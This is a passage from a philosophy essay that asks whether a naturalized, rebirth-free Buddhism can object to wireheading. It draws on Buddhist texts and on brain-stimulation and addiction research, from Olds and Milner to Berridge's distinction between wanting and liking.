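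In the 2019 essay, Lele adds an argument from Buddhist premises, though he says he is not entirely sure he agrees with it. He suggests that people believe in an afterlife because they can't bear the thought that they will cease to exist, so belief in rebirth is a form of clinging to the self. This may explain why many people hope for heaven, but it explains the Buddhist belief less well, because Buddhists traditionally regard rebirth as something to escape. In one discourse that Baker quotes, the Buddha says that we have shed more tears in past lives than there is water in the four great oceans. Even if clinging did produce the belief, the belief could still be true.

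A weaker way to restore rebirth, proposed by several Buddhist agnostics, is to act as if it were true. Finnigan examines this proposal in *Conventionalising rebirth*. She starts from Siderits's view that "person" is a useful fiction, because thinking of future pain as mine makes me want to prevent it, and what I then do really does prevent it. Belief in rebirth can also motivate useful action. Someone who wants a good rebirth may act kindly, and her kindness may make her and her neighbours happier now, but she gets the good rebirth she wanted only if rebirth occurs. Finnigan therefore defends the fiction conditionally, and she allows that many people have enough reason to act well without it.

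Pretending can't answer Westerhoff, because if nothing follows death, the device still ends its wearer's dukkha, whatever she pretended. The proposal is stronger as a wager. Finnigan points out that the Buddha offers one in an early discourse, where he argues that people who can't tell whether karma and rebirth are real do better to believe in them. On this reasoning, even a small chance of many future lives would be a reason not to rely on a device that works only in this one. But a person who refuses the device for that reason has become less certain of rebirth without giving it up.

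### Harm to survivors

The most immediate reply to Westerhoff is that he leaves out the effects on other people. A commenter on Lele's essay objected that every suicide and murder increases the suffering in the world. This matters a great deal in real life, and Lele agrees that a suicide tends to make many people suffer and probably increases the total suffering.

He doubts that it answers the philosophical argument. The early tradition gives priority to ending one's own suffering, and some of its best-known stories excuse the distress this causes. In Aśvaghoṣa's *Life of the Buddha*, for instance, the prince abandons his family to seek awakening. More importantly, harm to survivors does not count against ending all life at once, since nobody would be left to grieve.

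The reply is even weaker against the device. A wearer who withdrew from her family would hurt them, but one who stayed cheerful and kept her job might not. If everyone had a device, as the usual version of Nozick's thought experiment allows, even neglected relatives wouldn't suffer. A Buddhist could still say the relatives had lost something, but she would then be appealing to a good other than the absence of suffering.

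### What is good about being alive

Other replies change the goal. Tilmann Vetter, a scholar of early Buddhism, saw the difficulty before Westerhoff did. He wrote in 1988 that "If there is no rebirth, then one needs no path to salvation", because suffering ends at death anyway. According to a fuller quotation in the comments on Lele's essay, Vetter added that a modern Buddhist who can't believe in rebirth can still follow the Buddha in a significant way by rejecting a "purely negative interpretation of the goal". The commenter took this to mean that the path has positive benefits in this life.

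Vetter later offered a historical reason for thinking so. According to Bronkhorst (1998), in *Did the Buddha Believe in Karma and Rebirth?*, Vetter came to think that the Buddha at first sought and found a "deathless" state here and now, and engaged seriously with rebirth only after he began teaching. Vetter relied on the first discourse, which opens with the eightfold path and comes to the four truths later or, in some versions, not at all. Bronkhorst is unconvinced. He thinks the Buddha's followers may have devised the formula of four truths afterwards without changing what the Buddha taught, and he doubts that they could have remembered the Buddha's opinions from some forty years before his death, when he was still unknown. So the history gives a naturalized Buddhist little support, though she can adopt the positive goal on its merits.

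The essay *Demythologizing Nibbana* draws on Plato to defend such a goal. On this view, embodying some genuine goodness in one's life is what matters most in the end. Nibbāna is a supremely admirable state that a person can reach while alive, so her efforts would not be wasted even if there were no release from rebirth. Death is therefore no substitute, because a dead person isn't in any state.

Whether the device is a substitute depends on what the positive state contains. Thompson (2020), in *Clarifying Why I Am Not a Buddhist*, says that Buddhists who recast the path as a way to flourish conceive of awakening as a psychological state of well-being. If well-being means calm and contentment, a wireheading device would produce it. A Buddhist who says the state must be admirable has a better answer, since we don't usually admire people for how their implants are set. But she then has to say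 what we do admire, and whether the goal includes wisdom, for example.

Baker's article is the most direct reply to Westerhoff since 2020. Its title comes from a monk who told Baker that Buddhism without rebirth was "nihilism with a happy face". Baker distinguishes two pessimistic readings of the first noble truth and argues that Buddhists need not accept either. The first is that any experience containing dukkha is bad on balance. The second is that dukkha always outweighs the good over a whole unawakened life.

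Baker answers the claim about single experiences with the example of a walk beside a lake. The sun breaks through the clouds, and you feel uplifted and grateful to be alive. There is dukkha in this, because part of you may want the colours a little brighter, and you can't make the view last. But it doesn't follow that the experience is bad, just as a literary masterpiece with one typo is still a masterpiece. The pessimistic claim needs the further premise that experience contains nothing good, or that the good can never outweigh the dukkha, and Baker thinks both are plainly false.

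In the *Kālāma Sutta* the Buddha tells ordinary people to take up what they know for themselves to be wholesome. That advice would be pointless if unawakened people were too deluded to judge, as a traditionalist might object. Baker also reads the leper at the fire pit less severely than Harris does, taking it as a warning that craving leaves some dissatisfaction in every pleasure and that chasing pleasures brings no lasting well-being.

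The claim about whole lives is then hard to maintain. If single experiences can be good on balance, and experiences depend on causes and conditions, then a whole unawakened life can also be good on balance under the right conditions. This is compatible with Baker's concession, made for the sake of argument, that total human welfare may have been negative so far.

This is a good answer to the pessimism behind Westerhoff's argument. If life contains things worth having, death takes them away, so the absence of suffering is not the only thing to consider. But Baker is refuting a claim about all possible lives and is not trying to give every reason a person has to go on living. Many of those reasons, such as loved ones and meaningful work, do not depend on whether the person's good experiences outweigh the bad.

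But Baker's answer makes the device look better. Baker gives pleasure and a felt sense of meaning as examples of what makes an experience good, and a sufficiently good device could supply both. Baker also cites the traditional view that the gods enjoy "abundant happiness" in heaven as evidence that Buddhists think an unawakened life can be good. Buddhists traditionally add that these pleasures distract the gods from the path, but the distraction is a loss only if the path offers something the device does not.

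### More to life than ending suffering

Lele rejects the premise that ending suffering is the only aim. When he first raised the problem in 2010, he did not yet consider himself a Buddhist and was prepared to deny the first noble truth and say that life is good. By 2017 he was a Buddhist and wanted to keep that truth but limit what follows from it. In *Beyond the removal of suffering* he recalls hearing at age six, in India, about people who renounce the world, and declaring that "if you free yourself from sorrow, you also free yourself from joy." He still thinks a life without joy would not be worth living, which is a large part of why he married instead of becoming a monk.

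Lele borrows a point that the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made about John Stuart Mill. Mill could reasonably say that happiness is desirable because people desire it, but not that it is the only desirable thing. Lele applies this to Śāntideva, who wrote that nobody disputes that suffering should be prevented. Lele agrees, but says that many people dispute that preventing it should take precedence over everything else. One can grant that everything is dukkha and still say, like Nietzsche, that some of it is worth it. Lele therefore answers Westerhoff that there is "more to life than the removal of suffering".

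Adding further aims rules out death as a shortcut, but it rules out the device only if the right aims are included. Joy isn't enough, because the device offers joy without sorrow, which the six-year-old Lele thought nobody could have. Marriage is different, because the device can make someone feel loved but can't give her a husband. If she wants to be married, and not merely to feel married, she has a reason to object to anything that leaves her with only the feeling.

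That reason does not come from the third noble truth, and Lele doesn't claim it does. The texts he follows treat marriage as second best, for people too weak to be monks. In *Naturalizing Śāntideva's eudaimonism* (2017), Lele concedes that Śāntideva's view is too uncompromising to be compatible with Lele's answer, even though he reads Śāntideva as holding that virtue and the agent's well-being coincide.

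### Is it still Buddhism?

Westerhoff has a reply to all such changes, in a footnote that Lele quotes. He doubts that new conceptions of nirvana still belong to a naturalized form of Buddhism and suspects that they are "simply" a kind of naturalism. Lele accepts that calling oneself a Buddhist doesn't make one a Buddhist, but says Westerhoff needs to argue for his verdict. He adds that few Buddhists have ever been only Buddhists. Thai Buddhists, for example, love the *Rāmāyaṇa*, an Indian epic, and murals of it surround the monks in the country's most sacred temple. The murals probably have some purpose besides ending suffering.

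The Thai example shows that Buddhists can have other interests and remain Buddhists, but not that those interests belong to Buddhism. Revision within the tradition is better evidence for Lele's view. He notes in the 2019 essay that Nāgārjuna, the Chan master Linji and whoever wrote the *Lotus Sutra* all radically revised the path they inherited, and most people still count them as Buddhists.

Thompson, in *Cherry Picking the Bodhi Tree* (2020), supplies some of the argument that Lele asked Westerhoff for. Lele wants to keep Śāntideva's claim that good actions make this life go better and drop the claim that they lead to better rebirths. Thompson replies that, for Śāntideva, the claim about this life depends on the one about rebirth. Śāntideva pictures a beginningless series of lives in which everyone has been related to everyone else in countless ways. Without that picture, the "warrant and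 motivation drain away". This objection is strong against Lele's interpretation of Śāntideva but weaker against naturalized Buddhists in general, who can look for new support for the claim about this life, for instance in psychology.

The Cārvākas, the materialists of classical India, also believed that death is the end. In Tricycle, a reviewer of Siderits's book asks whether a materialist Buddhism would be the Cārvāka view under another name. The reviewer doesn't think so, but wants Siderits to show why not. A naturalized Buddhist can answer that she accepts no-self, blames craving for dukkha and trains to end it, none of which is Cārvāka teaching. That is enough to make her view recognizably Buddhist, even if she also values marriage or epic poetry. But if she rejects the device only because she values marriage, a Cārvāka could reject it for the same reason. For a Buddhist objection, she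 would do better to dispute the assumption, granted so far, that a device producing good feeling could end dukkha while its wearer was alive.

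## Does engineered pleasure still breed craving?

Two of the traditional arguments against engineered bliss, that pleasure ends and that it feeds craving, don't depend on rebirth or a transcendent nibbāna. If either is true of the pleasure produced by brain stimulation, a device that provides it will not end its wearer's dukkha, because she will eventually lose the pleasure or keep craving more. Both are factual claims, and scientists have been collecting evidence on them since the 1950s, much of it with electrodes.

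### Rats that worked for a current

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received one, according to *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then gave rats control of the current and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

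NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, an article on a science blog, explains the design. On two consecutive days, each rat spent time in a box with a large lever. For three hours, pressing the lever sent current to the electrode, and for another thirty minutes it did nothing. Olds and Milner calculated the percentage of thirty-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. If a rat pressed more often while the lever worked, they inferred that the current was rewarding. This happened when the electrode was in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus in the middle of the brain. At other sites the current made no difference, and at some the rats did everything they could to avoid it. Olds and Milner thought the septal reward might control an animal's behaviour more strongly than any previously used in experiments.

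Four years later, Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported hourly pressing rates. A rat whose pedal delivered no current stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, rats often pressed 5,000 times an hour. One rat, with its electrode further forward in the hypothalamus, kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach another lever. Well-fed rats endured far more painful foot shocks for brain stimulation than rats unfed for 24 hours endured for food.

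This seems to illustrate Aśvaghoṣa's comparison between satisfying desire and feeding a fire, but Olds also found sites where the rats seemed to have had enough. One rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed the pedal 1,000 times when it had access for an hour a day, and still only 1,000 times when it had access for a full day. Olds took this to be genuine satiation. So even in rats, whether stimulation satisfies depends on where the electrode is placed.

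The apparatus also encouraged constant pressing, because each press gave at most half a second of current and the rat had to let go and press again for more. A wirehead whose current ran all day would have no reason to press. The number of presses also measures how hard an animal will work for a reward, which may not match how much it enjoys the reward.

### Wanting without liking

Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, distinguish liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the motivation to pursue it. The two usually occur together, but they depend on different brain systems, and experimenters can change one without the other.

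Rats can't say what they like, so Berridge observes their facial reactions. Newborn babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. Counting these reactions measures liking separately from how much the animal eats or how hard it works for food.

Some of the most important evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists once thought produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the brain's main reward areas. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet they showed the normal signs of liking a sweet solution when experimenters ran it into their mouths.

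In 1991 Berridge and his colleague Elliot Valenstein found the reverse when they stimulated the hypothalamus of rats with the kind of electrode that rats will press a lever to turn on. During stimulation, the rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but they showed no more liking for sweet tastes. If anything, they reacted to sugar as though it were bitter.

Experimenters can increase liking itself only in much smaller areas, which Berridge and Kringelbach call hedonic hotspots. In a rat, the hotspot in the nucleus accumbens, a reward centre deep in the front of the brain, is about a cubic millimetre and fills about a tenth of the structure. An opioid drug injected there at least doubles the rat's liking reactions to sugar. Stimulating dopamine at the same spot makes the rat keener to eat but does not change its liking.

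Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that most so-called pleasure electrodes produced wanting without real pleasure. They grant that a taste test could miss some inner pleasure caused by an electrode, so they also went back to the records of human patients. Olds had also become cautious by 1977, when he wrote in his last publication that it was an unanswered question whether the rewarding sites had anything like pleasure in common.

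These findings complicate the argument that pleasure feeds craving, although a Buddhist might welcome them. *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, a Scientific American article by researchers in the field, even uses the Buddhist term, suggesting that stimulation may "merely precipitate craving". In the traditional chain of causes, craving arises from feeling. But if Berridge is right, the electrodes that kept rats pressing for a day and a night produced the craving directly, with little pleasure in between. The rats' behaviour is then a reason to avoid those electrodes, but not evidence that pleasure causes craving.

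A Buddhist could reply that craving also arises from painful and neutral feelings, so the rats may have been craving relief. That would preserve the traditional claim that feeling leads to craving, but it would mean that pleasure did not cause the rats' craving.

Wanting in Berridge's sense is also narrower than craving in the Buddhist sense. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, separates it from deliberate desires, such as an addict's sincere hope of quitting. Wanting is a pull that cues such as the sight of a drug can trigger, and it can affect people without their noticing. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users chose between two buttons. One gave salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried both equally, but they had pressed the cocaine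 button more.

Those users were drawn to something that gave them no pleasure, and they did not notice the pull, so it can hardly have made them miserable. On Siderits's account, craving presupposes an "I" for whom the outcome matters. Craving in this sense and wanting in Berridge's probably occur together in severe addiction. But a person could have the craving without much of the wanting if she felt no particular pull towards her device and still believed that her happiness was hers and must never stop.

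### Patients with electrodes

In the 1950s and 1960s, the American psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients' brains. Most of the patients were institutionalized for depression, schizophrenia or other psychiatric conditions. He often gave them a button that switched on the current, and Berridge and Kringelbach report that the patients typically used it avidly.

Yet Heath's own 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, describes two patients and concludes that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient had several buttons, and the one he pressed most made him feel that he was about to recall a memory. He never managed to recall it, which frustrated him.

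In the best-known human case of compulsive stimulation, a 48-year-old woman had an electrode implanted in her right thalamus, deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The current gave her erotic sensations, and she adjusted its strength with a dial. Portenoy and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, took her case as proof that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. According to a passage from their report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. For two years she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and did almost nothing.

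She sometimes begged others to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. This closely resembles the Buddha's image of the leper at the fire pit. It also fits Berridge's distinction between wanting and deliberate desire, since she wanted the current while also wanting to be rid of it. Her craving persisted even though her access to the current was nearly unlimited, so a reliable supply is not enough to make a wirehead content.

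One patient cannot show what every device would do, and a later case was much milder. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* discusses a 2012 medical paper, "How Happy Is Too Happy?", about a German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. He became happier as his doctor raised the voltage, until at the highest setting the happiness was too much for him. They chose a middle setting. Before going home, the man asked for a slightly higher one so that he could be a bit happier in the coming weeks, and the doctor refused.

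The 2012 paper reports that changing the stimulation setting can turn a healthy good mood into mania. It finds no convincing objection in principle to stimulating healthy people in this way, but opposes it for now because the benefits are unproven and the procedure is expensive and could cause severe harm.

The man's wish to be happier does not by itself show that the stimulation was bad for him, because he could have had the same wish with or without craving. A Buddhist might see early craving in his request, since he had been given relief and already wanted more. But people often ask for a little more of something good without suffering when they don't get it. His request was an ordinary preference if he went home and thought no more about the voltage, but closer to craving if he lay awake resenting the doctor.

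### Does satisfying a craving strengthen it?

The argument that pleasure feeds craving also includes the claim that satisfying a craving strengthens it. Research on addiction partly supports this. According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated use of an addictive drug makes susceptible people's dopamine systems more reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it, so each encounter triggers a stronger burst of wanting. The change can last months or years after they stop taking the drug.

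Robinson and Berridge proposed their theory partly in response to an older explanation of addiction, in which people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue to avoid the distress of withdrawal. Many addicts do take drugs for that reason. But some relapse long after withdrawal is over, when they are not in distress and may not even expect to enjoy the drug much. Robinson and Berridge's explanation is that wanting can keep growing while liking stays the same or declines.

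Ancient Buddhists would have recognised this description of a desire that grows as it becomes less rewarding. But it supports only a weaker version of their argument, for two reasons. First, the growing response is to drugs that act on the dopamine system, and no comparable finding shows that pleasure in general has this effect. Berridge's hotspot experiments suggest that someone could increase pleasure without affecting dopamine, though opioids, which act on the hotspots, can also be addictive. Second, the effect varies greatly between people. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, while fewer than 4 per cent of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem. A principled objection to wireheading has to apply to everyone, and this one would apply only to people vulnerable to the effect.

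Robinson and Berridge also note that early studies of sensitization, their term for this growing response, showed the importance of intermittent doses. A device that ran continuously might therefore sensitize its wearer less than one the wearer switched on and off. Nobody has tested this over a human lifetime, so it is only a reason not to assume that a wirehead would become like an addict.

### Does the pleasure last?

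Pleasure can end even while its source is still available, because the body gets used to the source. *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), an essay by the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez Emilsson, describes two ways the brain counteracts artificial happiness: a drug has less effect each time, and stopping it brings on the opposite feeling. Too much of something calming leads to a long period of low-level anxiety, and too much of something exciting leads to a long period of low-level depression. Gómez Emilsson therefore rules out amphetamines and traditional opioids as ways of becoming permanently happy.

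This is good evidence for the traditional argument that pleasure ends, and it makes the argument more precise. A person who loses the drug loses the pleasure and, for a time, feels worse than she did before taking it. The suffering of change here is partly a physical reaction, so someone with no craving might still feel some of it.

Gómez Emilsson thinks that electrodes avoid both effects. The British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, agrees. In *Wirehead Hedonism* he says that people can get bored of anything except pleasure, and that stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres "never palls". Experiments on rats seem to support this, since Olds found that they kept stimulating themselves at the same rate for an hour a day for months.

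But a steady rate of pressing does not show that the pleasure was steady. If Berridge is right, it may show only that the rats still wanted the current. The cocaine users kept pressing a button that gave them no noticeable feeling, and the woman with the thalamic electrode kept turning her dial through two years of frequent anxiety. Pearce may turn out to be right, but to find out whether engineered pleasure lasts, someone would have to measure liking for months or years in people who could describe it.

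### Designs for bliss without craving

In 2019 Habib and colleagues described a woman who had felt very little pain all her life. Doctors in Scotland noticed her in her mid-sixties, when she needed almost no painkillers after hand surgery that is usually very painful. She had often cut or burned herself without feeling it, and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. On standard questionnaires she had the lowest possible scores for anxiety and depression.

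She was missing a piece of DNA in a region now called FAAH-OUT. This region lies beside the gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical the body makes, and her blood contained unusually high levels of anandamide. In rats, according to Berridge and Kringelbach, injecting anandamide into part of the nucleus accumbens increases liking for a sweet taste, much as opioids do. We can only guess whether the same effect explains this woman's good mood. But her case shows that a person can be biologically disposed to feel better without the compulsion that took over the life of Portenoy's patient.

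The case is a limited argument against Buddhists. The woman felt little pain or anxiety, which is different from feeling constant bliss, and a low anxiety score does not show that she had no craving. Her burns also show why pain is useful. A Buddhist who accepts that painful feeling is not the same as dukkha has no reason to want a life without pain.

Pearce's proposal is designed to avoid that problem. He thinks everyone fluctuates around a genetically influenced level of happiness, and he wants to raise that level through genetic engineering. People would still feel better at some times than at others, so their feelings would still inform them, but even their worst moments would be pleasant. In a 2025 abstract on his website, HedWeb, he calls these variations "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". His organisation, BLTC Research (1999, since updated), says that this is not wireheading,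 because people could still think, plan and reflect. But raising the level genetically would still be a hedonic shortcut, because it would bypass understanding and conduct.

Pearce's future people could still crave. If an afternoon is merely good after a wonderful morning, someone may want the morning back. Pearce expects them to be highly motivated, and he sees it as a benefit that dopamine-raising drugs make people more eager to explore. So a Buddhist could say that he has made craving comfortable without removing it. But the traditional argument assumed that craving is unpleasant, and Pearce's people would never feel anything unpleasant. If their craving is still bad, it must be for some reason other than how it feels.

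Pearce also writes that rats and monkeys with unlimited heroin take it indefinitely but still find time to eat and sleep, whereas those with unlimited cocaine do almost nothing but take it and die within a month. He connects this with the idea that opioids act more directly on pleasure and that dopamine acts on desire. This fits Berridge's distinction and suggests that some routes to pleasure are less consuming than others, although an animal that takes heroin indefinitely is not free of craving.

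Gómez Emilsson deals with craving more directly. He describes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the excitement of stimulants or anticipation, slow euphoria is the relaxation of a massage or an opioid, and spiritual euphoria comes from a changed sense of the whole of life. Someone who could produce only one of them at will might get stuck in it. He is particularly worried about fast euphoria because it reinforces whatever a person is doing and can make the present moment feel like the only real life she has, so that going back to normal can feel like "a sort of death".

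Gómez Emilsson's solution is to rewire the brain so that the longer a person feels one kind of euphoria, the weaker it becomes and the easier another kind is to feel. Two imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, spend their mornings in energetic work, their afternoons in creative and mystical states and their nights in deep relaxation. He says this cycle would give them plenty of euphoria "with no craving as a result", because they wouldn't feel compelled to stay in any one state for long.

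No one has built anything like this, and Gómez Emilsson expects it to take billions of dollars of research. Even in theory, the cycle might only move craving from one kind of euphoria to the next at the right time of day. Leona and Link would not notice a problem as long as the next state always arrived. He also mentions that the couple had to accept that they couldn't have every euphoria at once. For a Buddhist, that acceptance would be the most interesting part of the story, but it is the only part he doesn't explain how to engineer.

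### If the supply never failed

Suppose engineers eventually overcome all these difficulties. They make a device that increases liking without increasing wanting, and it keeps its full effect for the wearer's whole life. The wearer enjoys the feeling but isn't drawn to it, doesn't try to increase it and doesn't tell herself that it must never end.

Then neither argument gives her a reason to refuse the device. Her pleasure lasts until she dies, and without rebirth she can't miss it afterwards. The device also doesn't feed craving. The findings about rats, addicts and patients are still true, but they are about other devices.

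Removing craving matters more than making the supply of pleasure reliable. A reliable supply would address only the complaint that pleasure ends, and Portenoy's patient was miserable even though she could use her device all day. If the wearer didn't crave the feeling, she would also be spared the suffering of change, and could have her device switched off as calmly as Harris's arahant finishes an apple, provided that the engineers had also prevented withdrawal.

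A Buddhist could object that such a device is impossible because pleasure always leads to craving in an unawakened mind. If craving means wanting in Berridge's sense, the evidence is mostly against this. Rats without dopamine still liked sugar, and Berridge and Kringelbach report that people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sweet tastes. The rats also show that an animal that wants nothing will starve, so the device would have to leave other motives alone. A Buddhist should accept this, because not every motive is craving.

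The objection is harder to dismiss if craving means grasping at the pleasure as "mine". No electrode experiment has tested whether people can have intense engineered pleasure for years without coming to think of it as theirs. But the objection is a claim about what would probably happen, and further evidence could show it to be wrong. It would give someone a good reason to be cautious about the first devices, but no reason to refuse one that turned out not to cause this grasping.

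The leper at the fire pit may still seem to show that something is wrong, and a suggestion from Berridge and Kringelbach makes the image more convincing. They think that strong wanting can be mistaken for pleasure because it makes everything seem attractive and exciting, and that this may explain some reports of pleasure from electrodes. If so, a person can be wrong about whether she is enjoying herself, and the Buddha's phrase about a mistaken perception of pleasure could be literally true of some of Heath's patients.

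But on this explanation wanting causes the mistake, and the improved device does not produce wanting, so we no longer have this reason to doubt its wearer when she says that she feels wonderful. Unlike the leper, who goes to the fire because his sores itch and would resist anyone who tried to keep him away from it, she has no itch and would not resist if someone took the device away. A Buddhist can still compare her to the leper on the ground that she is ignorant of her condition, but then he has to explain, without help from the leper story, what she is ignorant of and why it matters.

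## What if a device removed craving itself?

Buddhists can object to any device that supplies pleasure by saying that pleasure was never the goal, but that objection doesn't apply to a device that leaves pleasure alone and removes craving. Suppose a surgeon could implant one. The wearer would still taste her food, feel the cold and get up for work, because not every motive is craving, but she wouldn't grasp at pleasant things or struggle against painful ones. If craving is the origin of dukkha, according to the second noble truth, the operation would achieve in an afternoon what the path takes years or lifetimes to achieve. Nobody has built such a device, and perhaps nobody could, but the question here is what a Buddhist could say against it if it worked.

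### Why nothing produces nibbāna

The traditional answer is that no device could produce nibbāna. In the *Milindapañha*, King Milinda asks Nāgasena what in the world does not arise from karma, a cause or physical change, and Nāgasena names space and nibbāna. The king objects that nibbāna must have a cause, since the Buddha explained in hundreds of ways how to realize it. In Mendis's abridged edition, *Questions of King Milinda*, Nāgasena replies that the Buddha taught a way to realize nibbāna but never a cause for its arising. He compares nibbāna to the Himalaya, which a man of ordinary strength can walk to but can't bring here. Likewise, a person can reach nibbāna but can't bring it into being, because it is unconditioned and "made by nothing".

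Milinda suspects that if nothing produces nibbāna, it doesn't exist. Nāgasena answers that the wind exists even though nobody can show him its colour or shape, and that a purified mind can see nibbāna. This comparison is less convincing than the one with the mountain, because we know the wind exists from its effects on trees and skin.

The best-known scriptural support is a short saying in the Udāna, a collection of the Buddha's exclamations. In Thanissaro's translation, *Ud 8:3 Unbinding (3) (Nibbāna Sutta)*, the Buddha says there is an "unborn–unbecome–unmade–unfabricated", without which nobody would discern an escape from what is born and made. Translators disagree about how much this asserts. Where Thanissaro has "unborn", Sujato's *Udāna 8.3* has "free of rebirth", which sounds more like being rid of something than like a thing that exists. A naturalized Buddhist might prefer that sense,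 but the phrase still refers to rebirth. Thanissaro also points to a verse, found with the saying in another early collection, that calls the escape "permanent" and "unproduced", which favours Nāgasena's reading.

The mountain comparison implies that neither a device nor meditation could make nibbāna. But a man who can't carry the Himalaya home might still be driven there, and Milinda and Nāgasena agree that *realizing* nibbāna has a cause. Nothing in the comparison explains why that cause couldn't be an electric current.

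To rule out the device, a traditional Buddhist has to add that the path is the only way to reach nibbāna. Buddhaghosa, who compiled a manual of Buddhist practice around the fifth century, made this claim. In Ñāṇamoli's translation of the manual, *Visuddhimagga* (1956), he writes that nibbāna is "only reachable, not arousable, by the path", and that only someone who possesses the path can reach it. On his view, a device could help only by giving its wearer the virtue, concentration and understanding that make up the path, and then it would not be a hedonic shortcut.

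Buddhaghosa also considers an opponent who quotes a discourse that defines nibbāna as the destruction of greed, hate and delusion. He refuses to take the definition literally. If nibbāna were only that, it would be temporary, conditioned and "obtainable regardless of right effort", and he considers each of these consequences absurd. The last is close to the worry about wireheading, though he was writing in the fifth century.

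### When nibbāna is a state of mind

Batchelor accepts the definition that Buddhaghosa rejects. In *On freedom and nirvana* (2019), an interview with the writer Sam Harris, he adds that "unconditioned" means only unconditioned by greed, hatred and delusion. *The Flexible Appropriation of Tradition* (Higgins 2017), a review essay on Batchelor's books, describes his nirvana as a lucid state of mind that anyone can reach, in which greed, hatred and ignorance have ceased, "however momentarily". The *Milindapañha* also offers this view some support. In *Question on Cessation and Nibbāna*, the king asks whether cessation is nibbāna, and Nāgasena says that it is.

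Batchelor's nirvana is a state of a living mind, so it begins and ends, and it depends on sleep, food and training. He can accept that it is temporary and conditioned. But if training can cause it, something else might cause it too, with or without right effort. Nāgasena's answer, that the path leads to nibbāna as a road leads to a mountain it did not create, no longer helps, because Batchelor's nirvana does not exist independently of the person who reaches it.

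According to *Stephen Batchelor's After Buddhism*, a review in Lion's Roar, Batchelor translates taṇhā as "reactivity" rather than "craving". He says that freedom from reactivity is also a freedom *to* think, speak and act differently, and that nirvana is "an ethical space" rather than somewhere to rest apart from the world. This gives him a good objection to a device that leaves its wearer smiling in an armchair, but the wearer in our example goes to work and can use her freedom there.

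Batchelor also distinguishes stopping a reaction from seeing it stop, according to the notes for *Being completely human*, a Secular Buddhist Network course based on his talks. His third task is to see it stop. A woman whose reactions never start can't do this, except perhaps once, when the surgeon switches the device on. But she can notice afterwards that her mind is not reacting, which Batchelor, in Tricycle, already counts as resting in nirvana. His definition also includes the absence of delusion, which the device may not give her. The replies considered here concern craving and calm, and they don't depend on whether insight is part of the goal.

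### Calm that could fail

A naturalized Buddhist might object that calm that depends on a device isn't the stable calm Buddhists seek. The battery could run down, or the manufacturer could go bankrupt. If craving then returned, the wearer would have no practice in dealing with it and might be worse off than before getting the device. This is a sensible reason to distrust early devices, though more reliable ones might avoid the problem.

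A better device would not need a battery. A surgeon might use it to make one lasting change to the brain and then remove it. The patient's calm would then depend only on her brain. On the naturalized view, the same is true of a meditator's calm, and a stroke or dementia could end either.

Traditional Buddhists accept some of this dependence. When Milinda asks whether an arahant's mind depends on a body he can't control, Nāgasena says that it does. In Mendis's edition, hunger, fatigue, old age and disease come to an arahant as they do to everyone, and he can no more command his body than people can command the earth they live on. Traditional Buddhists would add that no disease can make an arahant crave again, but someone who believes that the mind depends on the brain can't be so sure.

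She can't fall back on the objection that both kinds of calm have causes, because that objection depends on there being something unconditioned. The verse that accompanies the Udāna saying calls everything produced "unfit for delight", but it also describes an escape into something unproduced.

Worrying on the wearer's behalf is also somewhat odd. Because she has no cravings, she doesn't crave lasting calm. The device might break down, and a prudent person would have it serviced, but this risk to her future doesn't spoil her present the way the threat of dismissal spoils Harris's imagined job.

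### Suppressing craving and ending it

A person in dreamless sleep has no craving, but nobody thinks she is awakened. Buddhaghosa makes a similar point against the view that nibbāna is just the absence of defilements (greed, hate, delusion and the like). Defilements can be absent before a person has reached the decisive stage of the path, so on that view the path would be pointless. A commentary that Ñāṇamoli translates in his notes distinguishes suppressing the defilements temporarily, as meditative absorption does, from cutting them off. Buddhists also describe latent tendencies, which can remain even when nothing provokes them.

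The commentary uses this distinction to argue that the unconditioned exists. Ordinary knowledge, whose objects are conditioned things or mere concepts, can only suppress the defilements or replace them with their opposites. Since some knowledge does cut them off, it must have an object that is neither, and that object is nibbāna. A naturalized Buddhist has to reject this argument. She can reply that knowledge doesn't need a special object to have a lasting effect, since people sometimes lose a fear for good by learning something ordinary.

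But she can keep the distinction between suppressing craving and cutting it off if she treats it as a distinction about dispositions. Someone is fully free of craving only if she wouldn't crave even when insulted, bereaved or offered a fortune, and if nothing has to hold the craving back. A device that detected each craving and cancelled it within a tenth of a second would fail this test, because the wearer would still have the tendency to crave even though she felt none of her cravings.

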